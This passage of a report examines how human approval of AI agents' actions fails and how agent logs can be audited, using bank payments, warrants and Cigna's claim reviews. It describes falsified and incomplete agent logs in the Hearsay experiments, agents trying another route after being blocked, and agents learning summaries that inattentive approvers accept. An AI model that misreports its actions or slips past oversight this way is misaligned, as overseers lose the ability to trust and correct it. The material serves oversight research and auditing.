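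Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In July 2023 it defended PxDx as a way to speed up payments, according to AIS Health's *News Briefs*. It said the system automatically paid the vast majority of claims and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But the share of claims that Cigna paid does not show how its doctors reviewed the others.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Courthouse News, Judge Dale Drozd found that the patients had adequately alleged that Cigna breached its duty to act in their interests, reasoning that a review in which a medical director merely pushes a button conflicts with the wording of the health plan. He dismissed their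 claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. In its answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal employee benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

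### Search warrants in three minutes

American police generally need a judge to approve a warrant before they search a home. Utah's electronic system records to the second when the judge opens an application and when they decide. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed about 33,500 applications made between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved 93 per cent of applications on first submission and 98 per cent eventually.

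To test whether these figures reflected experienced judges handling routine paperwork, the researchers excluded applications for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, which mostly follow a standard form. The median approval time rose only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. The length of an application had almost no relationship with the time a judge spent on it (the correlation was 0.069). One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading them all would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, and the fastest the researchers considered was 650.

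Another approval took 39 seconds. The officer had entered a phone in the form's field for the premises, and the judge's warrant repeated the mistake. The warrant authorised police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector but did not say whose it was. A visible error like this is better evidence of poor review than a short approval time alone.

Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. de Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down if something looks wrong. Judges must also give a reason for a denial, which would add time even if they read every application with equal care.

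Utah's courts reject the study's conclusions. In a statement reported by KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they said that they had pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes. For example, if nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12 minutes and the median is three. The researchers' average was about nine minutes, even after they removed seventeen reviews that had apparently lasted more than sixty hours. The effect of long reviews explains the gap between the average and the median, but it does not settle the courts' complaint about errors in the data.

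De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how long a proper warrant review takes. They also could not compare refused applications with approved ones, because the state deletes the text of refused applications within weeks or months. A company that keeps records of only the payments it approved would have the same trouble judging its approvers.

### Replace the approver or redesign the job

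Anthropic concluded from its tests that an automated check should replace most approvals of single actions. It made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the check to most of its apps. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

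Mitchell and colleagues argue that people fail at oversight because the work is badly designed for them. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice people get for the rare occasions when they must step in. An accounts clerk who hasn't checked a supplier's details by hand for a year will be poorly prepared when the payment agent fails.

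Employers would reserve human attention for decisions that need judgement and leave the rest to software. They would enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also drop productivity targets that reward speed and bar people from giving approvals they benefit from.

The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and her co-authors accept automated checks and Anthropic keeps human review for serious cases. The two sides disagree about how much human failure better working conditions could prevent. Anthropic's experiment does not settle this, because it tested people with the stream of single prompts that Mitchell and her co-authors criticise. The higher rejection rate for plans is some evidence for redesign. But their position paper combines measures from earlier research with some new ones, and nobody has tested the whole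 package. The paper also cites early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

Which approach works better probably depends on the decision. An automated check is well suited to spotting a command that deletes a database. But finding out whether a supplier really changed banks requires a phone call to the supplier, which neither fresh attention nor more computing power can replace.

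*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and recommends human decisions at set points, depending on the risk and whether the action is reversible. Companies could relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. But if they judge reliability by a 97 per cent approval rate, they could give the agent too much freedom because its approvers were inattentive.

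Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, an agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Developers would need to know which approvals followed real scrutiny before training on them.

When an automated check replaces the approver, the record should name the check and its version as the decision-maker, identify whoever chose to rely on it, and include its measured error rates. It should also preserve what the check received. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it can't verify whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A blocked agent tries another route, so the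 record also has to link the blocked action to whatever the agent did next.

If a person remains the approver, the record for the $48,000 payment could include their workload, when they last took a break, whether they asked for more information and how they did on recent planted tests.

### Testing and timing approvers

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for changes in a reviewer's behaviour. Review times might fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the requests become more complex. A reviewer might also stop asking for information even when the stakes go up. Eight seconds may be enough for an approver to review the electricity bill, but the same approver probably needs longer for a first payment to a new account.

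To run a planted test, a company could submit a false invoice with a changed account number and set the payment system to discard the payment if somebody approves it. The invoice has to resemble a real fraud, because catching an absurd one proves little. The company must mark the invoice as a test in the record, so that an auditor does not count its refusal as a real one, but the approver must not see the mark before deciding.

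One person's score can easily mislead. Suppose fifty approvers each catch nine frauds in ten over the long run, and each faces twenty planted tests. By chance alone, about two of the fifty will miss five or more. The tests can also change the behaviour they measure. Planting twenty among 1,000 requests that already include ten dangerous ones triples the number of dangerous requests, which may make approvers more alert. Mitchell and her co-authors propose responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining.

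Employers can also use these measures to pressure staff. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A follow-up investigation by the same news organisations, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, described a monthly dashboard that let more than 70 doctors compare their output. Three former medical directors said the dashboard made it clear that Cigna valued speed. One of them, Debbie Day, alleged that speed affected raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors and expected thorough and independent reviews.

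People also learn to satisfy whatever their employer measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the company sets a minimum review time, approvers can leave the page open while they do something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues make this objection to a compulsory timer for judges, which would keep police officers waiting without necessarily making them read more. A refusal target is worse, because an approver who must refuse 3 per cent of requests can choose them at random, which delays payments to honest suppliers and catches almost no fraud.

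Random audits are harder to game because the approver doesn't know which decisions an auditor will check. de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a second judge occasionally review all of a colleague's decisions from a given hour. They also recommend showing judges their own review times, since the judges they spoke to were shocked to learn that some reviews took less than a minute.

However, audits find rare mistakes slowly. The random approver in the earlier example approves about 970 requests, of which about ten are dangerous. An auditor who rechecks fifty of those approvals has about a 40 per cent chance of finding even one dangerous request. Given twenty planted tests, the same approver would almost certainly miss at least seventeen.

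## Who writes the record and what it may leave out

Approval rates, review times and test scores all come from records, often written by the software under examination. If the program that runs the payment agent fails to log the payments the agent made without asking for approval, the approver's figures will look normal.

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event of the relevant kind. Cryptography can protect a record's integrity, but a record can pass every cryptographic check and still be incomplete.

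### Chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash chain protects a whole log by including each entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next one. For a log of three payments, the software works as follows:

1. It hashes the first entry together with a fixed starting value, which gives fingerprint 1.
2. It hashes the second entry together with fingerprint 1, which gives fingerprint 2.
3. It hashes the third entry together with fingerprint 2, which gives fingerprint 3.

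In general:

*hᵢ* = H(*rᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*)

where *rᵢ* is the new entry, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two and H is the hash function. If somebody later changes the account number in the first entry, fingerprint 1 no longer matches, and neither do the two that follow.

However, anyone who can write to the log can change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on software that attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses, points out that a chain of fingerprints alone exposes local edits but not a complete rewrite.

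A digital signature stops outsiders from forging entries because they lack the signing key. But the company whose log is in question usually holds that key, so it can rewrite the chain and sign the new version.

An outside checkpoint closes this gap. Suppose the company sends its latest fingerprint to a public timestamping service every evening at six. If it rewrites Monday's entries on Thursday, the new chain will not match the fingerprint the service received on Monday evening. The company can still rewrite anything logged since the last checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints narrow that window, but Brömme notes that they cost more and reveal more about the log's activity. A checkpoint also shows only that the fingerprint existed by six o'clock, not when the payments took place.

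### Payments that never reached the log

Suppose the agent makes four payments and its software logs only three. The chain covers the three entries, the signatures are valid and the checkpoint matches, so these checks don't reveal the missing payment. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry, because the log will run from 1 to 3 without a gap.

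Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. For the payments, an auditor checks each log entry against the bank statement to find invented entries, and checks each payment on the statement against the log to find missing ones.

The bank statement is an independent record, meaning a record of the same event written by a system the audited party does not control. It can show that the $48,000 left the account, but the bank may not know who in the company approved the payment.

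### An experiment with 28 falsified logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a log's hash chain reveals falsification by the software that keeps the log. They used aider, a programming tool that runs an AI model, and added a hash chain to its log. In 14 runs they made aider omit the model's reply from the log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had not produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which was close to inevitable because aider computed the chain from whatever it had written.

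The researchers also kept a log outside aider's control, which recorded every message between aider and the model, each program that started and each file that changed. They then compared the two logs by fixed rules and found all 28 falsehoods. They counted anything found only in the outside log as an omission, and anything found only in aider's log as an invention or an alteration.

This was their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In a stricter test, they fixed the rules before collecting 84 new logs from three programming tools. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented material flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it had found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The researchers then lengthened their list of exceptions, which reduced the false alarms to one.

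Logs can also lose entries when nobody is trying to falsify them. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one instruction from its model at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single instruction, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified tool and found rejected replies missing from the logs of 19 out of 28 runs, although each log looked complete.

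Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with another log when checking for alterations. The researchers altered one passage in each of 115 logs and gave the copies to twenty volunteers, with three reading each copy. By majority vote, the volunteers identified 37 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. One AI model identified 49 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the unaltered ones.

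It also matters where the second log gets its data. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The outside copy of the model's messages therefore contained the same false result, but the record of the programs that had run exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, an outside copy of the payment agent's messages might repeat a false report that a payment had been stopped, while the bank's records would show that the money had left.

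Somebody could also rewrite the outside log. In the 84-log test, the researchers checked their outside log against the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. But the experiments do not show whether an outside log would expose an invented approval, because they covered only programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and three of the five tools ran with every confirmation answered in advance. An approver's click does not have to pass through the AI model, so the company needs another system to record it, such as the authorization server that issues grants.

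Few systems appear to have such a second writer. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked at 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring logs, but only four clearly showed a check independent of the agent. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't describe publicly.

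### Fixing the claim before opening the logs

A second record is useful only if the auditor knows what it is supposed to establish. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the records needed to settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
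- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claims "Our agent is safe" and "a person approves every payment" both fail this test, whatever the logs contain. An auditable version might be "Every payment the agent made from the main account in May met version 12 of the payments policy", with the bank statement and the authorization server's log named as the evidence. Setting the rule in advance also stops the company from deciding, after it finds an unapproved payment, that a "yes" in a chat window had counted as approval.

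The method borrows from assurance work, in which an accountant asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The verdict is one of three:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and every one of them complied.
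- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao leaves out the sampling and size thresholds of a financial audit, so a single unapproved $40 payment would contradict the claim.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao proves this in a simplified model where the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and independent writers accurately record everything that passes through their systems. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

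Suppose an agent makes two payments in May, both approved. In a second case, it also makes a third payment that nobody approved and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the third payment happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This is the *same-records lemma*, and three conditions follow from it.

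The first is coverage. However many approved payments the log contains, the agent could have left out another payment made in May. A sound rule cannot return "supported" if such a payment could have happened without changing any independent record. The auditor needs evidence that would have revealed the missing payment, such as statements for every account the agent can use.

The second condition is authorization. The payments are now the same in both versions of May, but in one version nobody approved the $48,000 and the agent's software logged an approval anyway. If only that software records approvals, the records are again identical. An independent record has the same problem if it shows that someone approved a payment to the supplier but omits the account number, because that person may have approved the old account. The independent record therefore has to tie the approval to the action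 arguments that the policy covers. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft omit values such as the recipient.

The third condition is that the record must be complete as well as unaltered. Suppose the company adds a hash chain, signatures and an outside checkpoint to the agent's log. The omitted payment doesn't affect any of them, so they are the same in both versions of May, and the verdict is still "undecidable".

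The claim that every payment was approved is much easier to contradict than to support. Suppose the bank statement shows 1,000 payments by the agent and the auditor finds approvals for 999. If the approval log is complete and has no entry for the remaining payment, the claim is contradicted, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor would need all 1,000 approvals and evidence that there was no 1,001st payment. Even the three conditions together are not enough to support it, because the agent must also have no way to pay outside the recorded route.

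The model assumes that the agent's log contains no invented entries, which is generous to the audited party. Dai and colleagues easily made a tool produce false log entries, and somebody who misused an account shared with the agent might want such entries in the agent's log so that the agent is blamed. If entries can be invented, the auditor can't use an action that appears only in the agent's log to contradict a claim. The lemma still holds because its proof doesn't depend on this assumption.

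### The document agent's emails

Zhao works through a case in which a firm's document agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email.

The auditable version is narrower, covering only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 under version 3 of policy P-7. Each email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the agent sent the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so approving a batch counts.

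The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. Separate teams supply the last two logs, so those logs are independent of the team that runs the agent but not of the firm's management.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and allows the agent to email any address, although the agent's task involves just one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true, because the configuration does not show which emails the agent sent in March.

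In State B, the three logs are consistent about an email labelled tx-19. The server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about March lacks support until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under the user's account, with no reference to a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued a grant, this one email contradicts the claim. The user may still have wanted to send it and clicked "yes" deliberately, but P-7 required a grant.

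State D shows why the server's log has to be complete. The agent's log contains no grant for another email, tx-31, and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The lost portion may have contained a grant, so the verdict for tx-31 is undecidable. A missing hour before tx-23 could have made the verdict for that email undecidable too.

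A dishonest firm has a reason to lose its logs, since "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao has the auditor report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. A firm could go further and make it a policy violation to send an email without preserving its grant.

In State E, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification, but it lists three emails where the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but it remains undecidable because nobody knows who sent it. The auditor could tell who sent it if the gateway recorded which program sent each email.

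Zhao constructed these records for teaching and did not run an agent. Nobody has tested the method. A proper test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete some records or re-sign a shortened log, and count how often auditors reached the correct verdict.

### What each piece of evidence assumes

The method relies on auditors knowing what each record can establish. Brömme's evidence model addresses this by breaking a claim about evidence into six parts: the event, the property claimed, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it guards against. For the approval of the $48,000 payment, some of these claims would be:

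| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approval record | The record matches the version hashed earlier | The company kept the record and can reproduce its exact form | Whether its contents are true |
| Outside checkpoint | The hash existed by a certain time | Outsiders can verify the checkpoint | When the approval took place |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Only the approver could use that key | What the approver intended |
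| Entry in the logging system | The event passed through that system | The agent cannot bypass it unnoticed | Whether other events went elsewhere |

Brömme also gives a simple measure of coverage:

*C* = *M* ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of events that should have left a record and *M* is the number of those for which the auditor finds one. If a run of sixty payments requires sixty separate approvals and the auditor finds 57, coverage is 95 per cent. But *N* has to come from outside the log. If the company counts the 57 entries in its log and takes that as the number expected, coverage is always 100 per cent.

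Zhao provides a rule for combining such claims into a verdict, which Brömme's model lacks. But Zhao's proofs assume that independent writers are accurate, and Brömme's list prompts an auditor to question that assumption. In the email case, an auditor would ask how the firm knows that every external email passes through the gateway, and who could change that setting.

If another AI system does the auditing, someone has to check that system too. Brömme would give it separate keys and its own source of records, and have people regularly compare samples of its findings with the evidence. Brömme concedes that this may only move the problem up a level.

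### Two draft standards for AI logs

Companies may soon have common technical rules for logging. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by the German standards body DIN. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. Zhao cites an ISO project record that puts it at stage 50.20, the final vote, from 28 August.

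The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. The European standards organisations (CEN-CENELEC) published the draft for consultation in May as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and Zhao reports that its status was "Under Approval" by 29 September. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, which would be about six months before the AI Act's logging duties begin to apply to uses such as recruitment.

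Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundations and the European one connects them to the Act. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The catalogue does not yet list prEN 18229-1 as harmonised.

The draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems. It covers storage, log protection, privacy, and events that help people analyse hazards, detect major changes to a system and monitor its operation. Its only separate clause on the people involved in review is in the part on remote biometric identification, which would not cover a recruiter who reviews an agent's rejections. Zhao wants guidance to go further and have each deployment name a second writer for every type of consequential action, then routinely compare the two records.

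### The cost of a second writer

A second log costs money, and it can double the number of places from which personal data might leak.

The software can be cheap. The outside log that Dai and colleagues built took about 230 lines of standard code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. It needed to store only 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, but their version stored 2.78 times as much because it kept every rewrite of two tools' log files. Investigating mismatches is likely to cost more. If the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of every 115 logs, as it did before the researchers lengthened the exceptions, a company would need staff just to clear the false alarms.

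Banks already record payments and mail gateways already record deliveries, so for many actions the company only has to compare those records with the agent's. The company may need a new system for actions that leave no trace elsewhere, such as changes to a database that the agent's own team administers.

Privacy is harder to protect because a complete copy of an agent's messages can include every invoice, job application and private email it reads. Zhao proposes that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the $48,000 payment, those fields might be the payment's reference number, amount and time, the grant's number and a salted hash of the account number.

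A smaller record exposes fewer kinds of falsehood. Those five fields could reveal an unapproved payment, but not a false sentence in the summary the agent showed the approver. The second writer could also store a salted hash of each message. An auditor could then verify any message the company produced and see that others were missing, but could not recover the text of the missing ones. The company therefore has to decide which claims it wants to be able to prove before deciding what to delete.

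Different readers of the records need different access. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views linked to the same action. An auditor may need the policy version and the permissions, while a rejected job applicant may need only the action that affected them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected.

The two records also have to be kept for the same length of time. If the company keeps the agent's log for a year but the mail gateway deletes its own after thirty days, an auditor can check for missing emails only from the last thirty days.

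## A worked approval record and how an auditor would test it

With a second writer in place, the company's record of the $48,000 payment can hold more than "approved", a name and a time. In this worked example, the approver is the company's treasury manager. The agent requests approval at 14:05 on Thursday, 14 May 2026, and the money leaves at 17:00.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running many agents together, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. Its record of that decision contains the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. The record below also covers what the treasury manager could have done instead and how the software would have responded.

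| Field | Value | Written by | Claim it supports | What its absence would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay $48,000 for invoice 7731 to the account ending 4417; hash of all the arguments; a clerk entered the new account on 12 May | Approval service; the payment adapter recomputes the hash | The approved payment is the one that ran | Whether the account or amount changed after approval |
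| Material displayed | Old account (ending 0926) beside the new one; "14 earlier payments went to 0926"; the clerk's note of a call to the supplier; display hash | Approval service, with a full copy in a restricted archive | The screen showed the change | Whether she saw only a name and an amount |
| Role and limit | Treasury manager; $100,000 to verified accounts, $60,000 for a first payment to a new one; policy version 12; no revocation by 17:00 | Authorization server | She had authority over this payment | Whether her limit covered new accounts |
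| Options offered | Approve, reject, hold, ask for information, escalate | Approval service | She had choices besides approving | Whether she had only "yes" and "no" |
| Deadline and default | 17:00; with no answer, the payment waits and the request goes to her deputy | Approval service | Silence would not have released the money | Whether the payment would have left anyway |
| Escalation contact | Finance director, with a named deputy; reply within four hours; the payment waits | Approval service, from the staff directory | She could pass the decision up | Whether anyone would have received it |
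| Decision and reason | Approved at 14:32:10, four minutes after opening the request; "Supplier confirmed by phone, number on file" | Her security key signs; the authorization server logs the grant | She decided, and at that time | Who approved, when and on what stated ground |
| Version of the gate | Approval service 5.2, payment adapter 3.1, hash of the settings | Deployment system | Tests of the gate apply to this payment | Whether this software obeyed refusals |
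| Outcome | $48,000 left for the account ending 4417 at 17:00:08 | Bank | The payment ran once, after the approval | Whether, when and where the money went |

The agent wrote none of these entries, and the treasury manager typed only the reason. Separate teams run the internal systems, although senior management could pressure all of them. Only the bank's entry comes from outside the company.

### Five claims about one payment

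The auditor fixes the decision rule for each claim before opening the records, and then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

The records support the claim that an authorised person approved the payment before it ran. The authorization server logged the grant at 14:32:10 and the bank recorded the same amount and account at 17:00:08, so a small clock error could not have reversed their order. The treasury manager's limit covered a first payment to a new account. If a supervisor with a $10,000 limit for new accounts had approved it, the same records would contradict the claim. The auditor also checks who controls the register of approvers' keys. Schrock warns that a company running the approval service could register its own key under a real approver's name, so someone else has to vouch for each entry.

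*The software showed her that the bank details had changed.* The auditor hashes the archived screen and compares the result with the hash she signed. The hashes would match even if the screen had shown the wrong "old" account, so the auditor also confirms from earlier bank statements that the fourteen payments went to the account ending 0926. Both checks pass, so the claim is supported, assuming her device displayed what the approval service sent.

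*A refusal would have blocked the payment.* The company rehearsed a refusal on a copy of the system on 22 April, and the stand-in for the bank received nothing. The copy's versions and settings match those stored with the payment. The bank statement has no entries matching nine real refusals made since then. This evidence is enough to support the claim because the gate is ordinary software that follows fixed rules. If an AI model decided whether to wait for an answer, the auditor would need many more trials. Deng and colleagues saw no refused action go ahead in 100 trials of each model, and still put the upper limit on each model's failure rate at 3.7 per cent. With no rehearsal and no earlier refusals, the verdict would be undecidable, even if the screen clearly displayed a reject button.

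*She could have escalated.* The stored screen includes the option to escalate, and the record names the finance director, who was at work that day. A reply might have taken until 18:32, after the payment was due to leave, so the claim depends on whether the gate would have held the payment. On 29 April another approver escalated a payment under the same version of the gate, and the bank received no instruction until the director answered the next morning. This supports the claim but does not establish that she felt free to escalate.

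An auditor cannot determine from the record whether the treasury manager understood the risk. She may have considered that a thief could have sent the new account number and concluded that the call to the supplier ruled this out. Or she may have typed the sentence she types for every changed account while thinking about something else. The screen, the four minutes, the signature and the reason would be the same in either case.

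The auditor also cannot name a missing record that would settle the claim. According to Zhao, even complete logs cannot show what an approver understood. An interview would add some evidence, but by then the approver would know why the auditor was asking. The company can instead make narrower claims, such as that she had completed fraud training or had caught most of her recent planted tests. Zhao makes a similar point about the EU AI Act. The Act requires that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system's limitations and stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it, and a log of confirmations is not evidence of either.

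Suppose the supplier complains in June that the money never arrived, and it turns out that a thief had diverted its telephone line. None of the five verdicts changes. The payment was a fraud, but the person who approved it had the authority to do so, had the relevant facts on her screen and could have stopped it. The record still helps the investigators because it shows that the control failed at the telephone check.

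### A quarter's 1,200 approvals

An auditor assessing a whole quarter can't spend a day on each payment, so they test a sample. Suppose the agent made 1,200 payments that required approval. The auditor draws 59 at random and tests each record against the same list, counting a record as defective if a required field is missing or wrong. None of the 59 records is defective.

If 5 per cent of the records were defective, each one drawn would have a 95 per cent chance of being sound. The chance of drawing 59 sound ones in a row would be:

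0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If 5 per cent or more of the records were defective, a sample of 59 would contain no defective records less than once in twenty times. That is what "95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent are defective" means. A sample of 58 is just too small, because at a 5 per cent defect rate it would be clean 5.1 per cent of the time. These figures assume a very large population. If 60 of 1,200 records were defective, the chance of a clean sample of 59 would be slightly lower, about 4.5 per cent.

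Auditors usually look the answer up in a table. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reproduced from the American accounting profession's sampling guide, gives an upper limit of 5.4 per cent for 55 clean records and 4.9 per cent for 60. A single defect among 60 records raises the limit to 7.7 per cent. The auditor would then need to test about 100 records in total, with no second defect, to bring the limit back under 5 per cent.

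The result depends on how the auditor draws the sample. A standard from Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection. The approval log omits payments that nobody approved, so the auditor should sample from the bank statement. Under the same standard, a selected item counts as a deviation if the auditor cannot test it by the planned method or a suitable alternative. If the company has lost its record of the screen the approver saw for one of the 59 selected payments, and no suitable alternative test exists, the auditor must count a deviation and may not substitute another payment.

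A sample with no defects is compatible with up to 59 defective records in the quarter. Sampling is also a poor way to find a single fraud, since one bad payment among 1,200 has only a 4.9 per cent chance of being selected. Software can compare the amounts, accounts, limits and times for all 1,200 payments. The auditor can then use the sample for checks that need human judgement, such as whether the screen made the change of account easy to see.

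The 95 per cent figure does not measure the quality of the approvers' judgement, because a poor decision is not a defect under this definition. Someone who approves every request without reading it can leave 1,200 flawless records. The figure does not cover the auditor's judgement either. An auditor who fails to notice a misleading screen will count it as sound. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, notes that evaluating a sample concerns only whether it contains a proportionate share of the deviations, not how the auditor treats them.

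### The proof drill and the Agent Audit Trail

A company may keep all these records and still be unable to find them. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a March 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a regular exercise to test whether it can. A team from several departments picks one recent case that an AI system influenced and assembles a file that an outside reviewer can follow from beginning to end. Bouzoukas suggests a time limit of 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, adjusted for risk. If the team can't produce the file, somebody has to fix the gap and the team has to repeat the test, though the failure doesn't prove wrongdoing.

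The file has four parts. The first is a timestamped record of the input, the output, the action and any human edits. The second describes the system in use, including the model, its instructions and its key settings. The third traces the main inputs to their sources. The fourth names the person responsible for review and escalation, and lists the checks made and any later changes to the system.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing, and its timetable for the EU AI Act predates the postponement in July. Each entry has twelve compulsory fields, one of which records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. If the software denies an action, it must write the entry beforehand, because a denial logged only afterwards is no evidence that the software enforced it.

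| Field in the payment record | Proof drill | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Included | Hash of the arguments only |
| Material displayed | Missing; covers the system's inputs, not the reviewer's screen | Missing; optional hash of what the agent sent when escalating |
| Role and limit | Named owner, no limit | Operator's role or pseudonym, no limit |
| Options offered | Missing | Missing |
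| Deadline and default | Missing | "Timeout" as an outcome, no default |
| Escalation contact | Named owner | Recipient of an escalation that took place |
| Decision and reason | Reviewer and edits; reasons only for later system changes | Reason for an override; no field for a plain approval |
| Version of the gate | System version, settings and approved changes | Agent version; optional policy reference |
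| Outcome | Included | Included |

Neither format requires evidence that a refusal would have worked. The drill's file could include a refusal rehearsal among the "checks", but the essay does not require one.

A reader could also mistake an "approve" entry in the Agent Audit Trail for a human approval. In the draft's main example, an agent transfers £500, and an entry with the decision type "approve" comes ten milliseconds before the transfer. The agent made that decision, with a stated confidence of 0.97, and no person took part. An optional field counts the "alternatives considered" by the agent, not by an approver. A company using this format for human approvals would have to add its own fields.

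The payment record could use ideas from both. The drill tests whether staff can find the evidence, and Sharif's separate entries for the authorisation and the result make it harder to pass off a later note as an earlier decision.

### Records for a standing rule

The finance director's standing rule lets the agent pay any invoice under $50,000 without asking anyone, provided the invoice matches a purchase order. The approval record must therefore prove the director's adoption of the rule. Most of the fields still apply, but their contents differ.

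| Field | In the record of the rule |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Wording, version and hash of the rule; a cap on the daily total; exclusions, such as any account that has changed since the last verified payment |
| Material displayed | Last year's payments that the rule would have released, with those that staff had refused marked |
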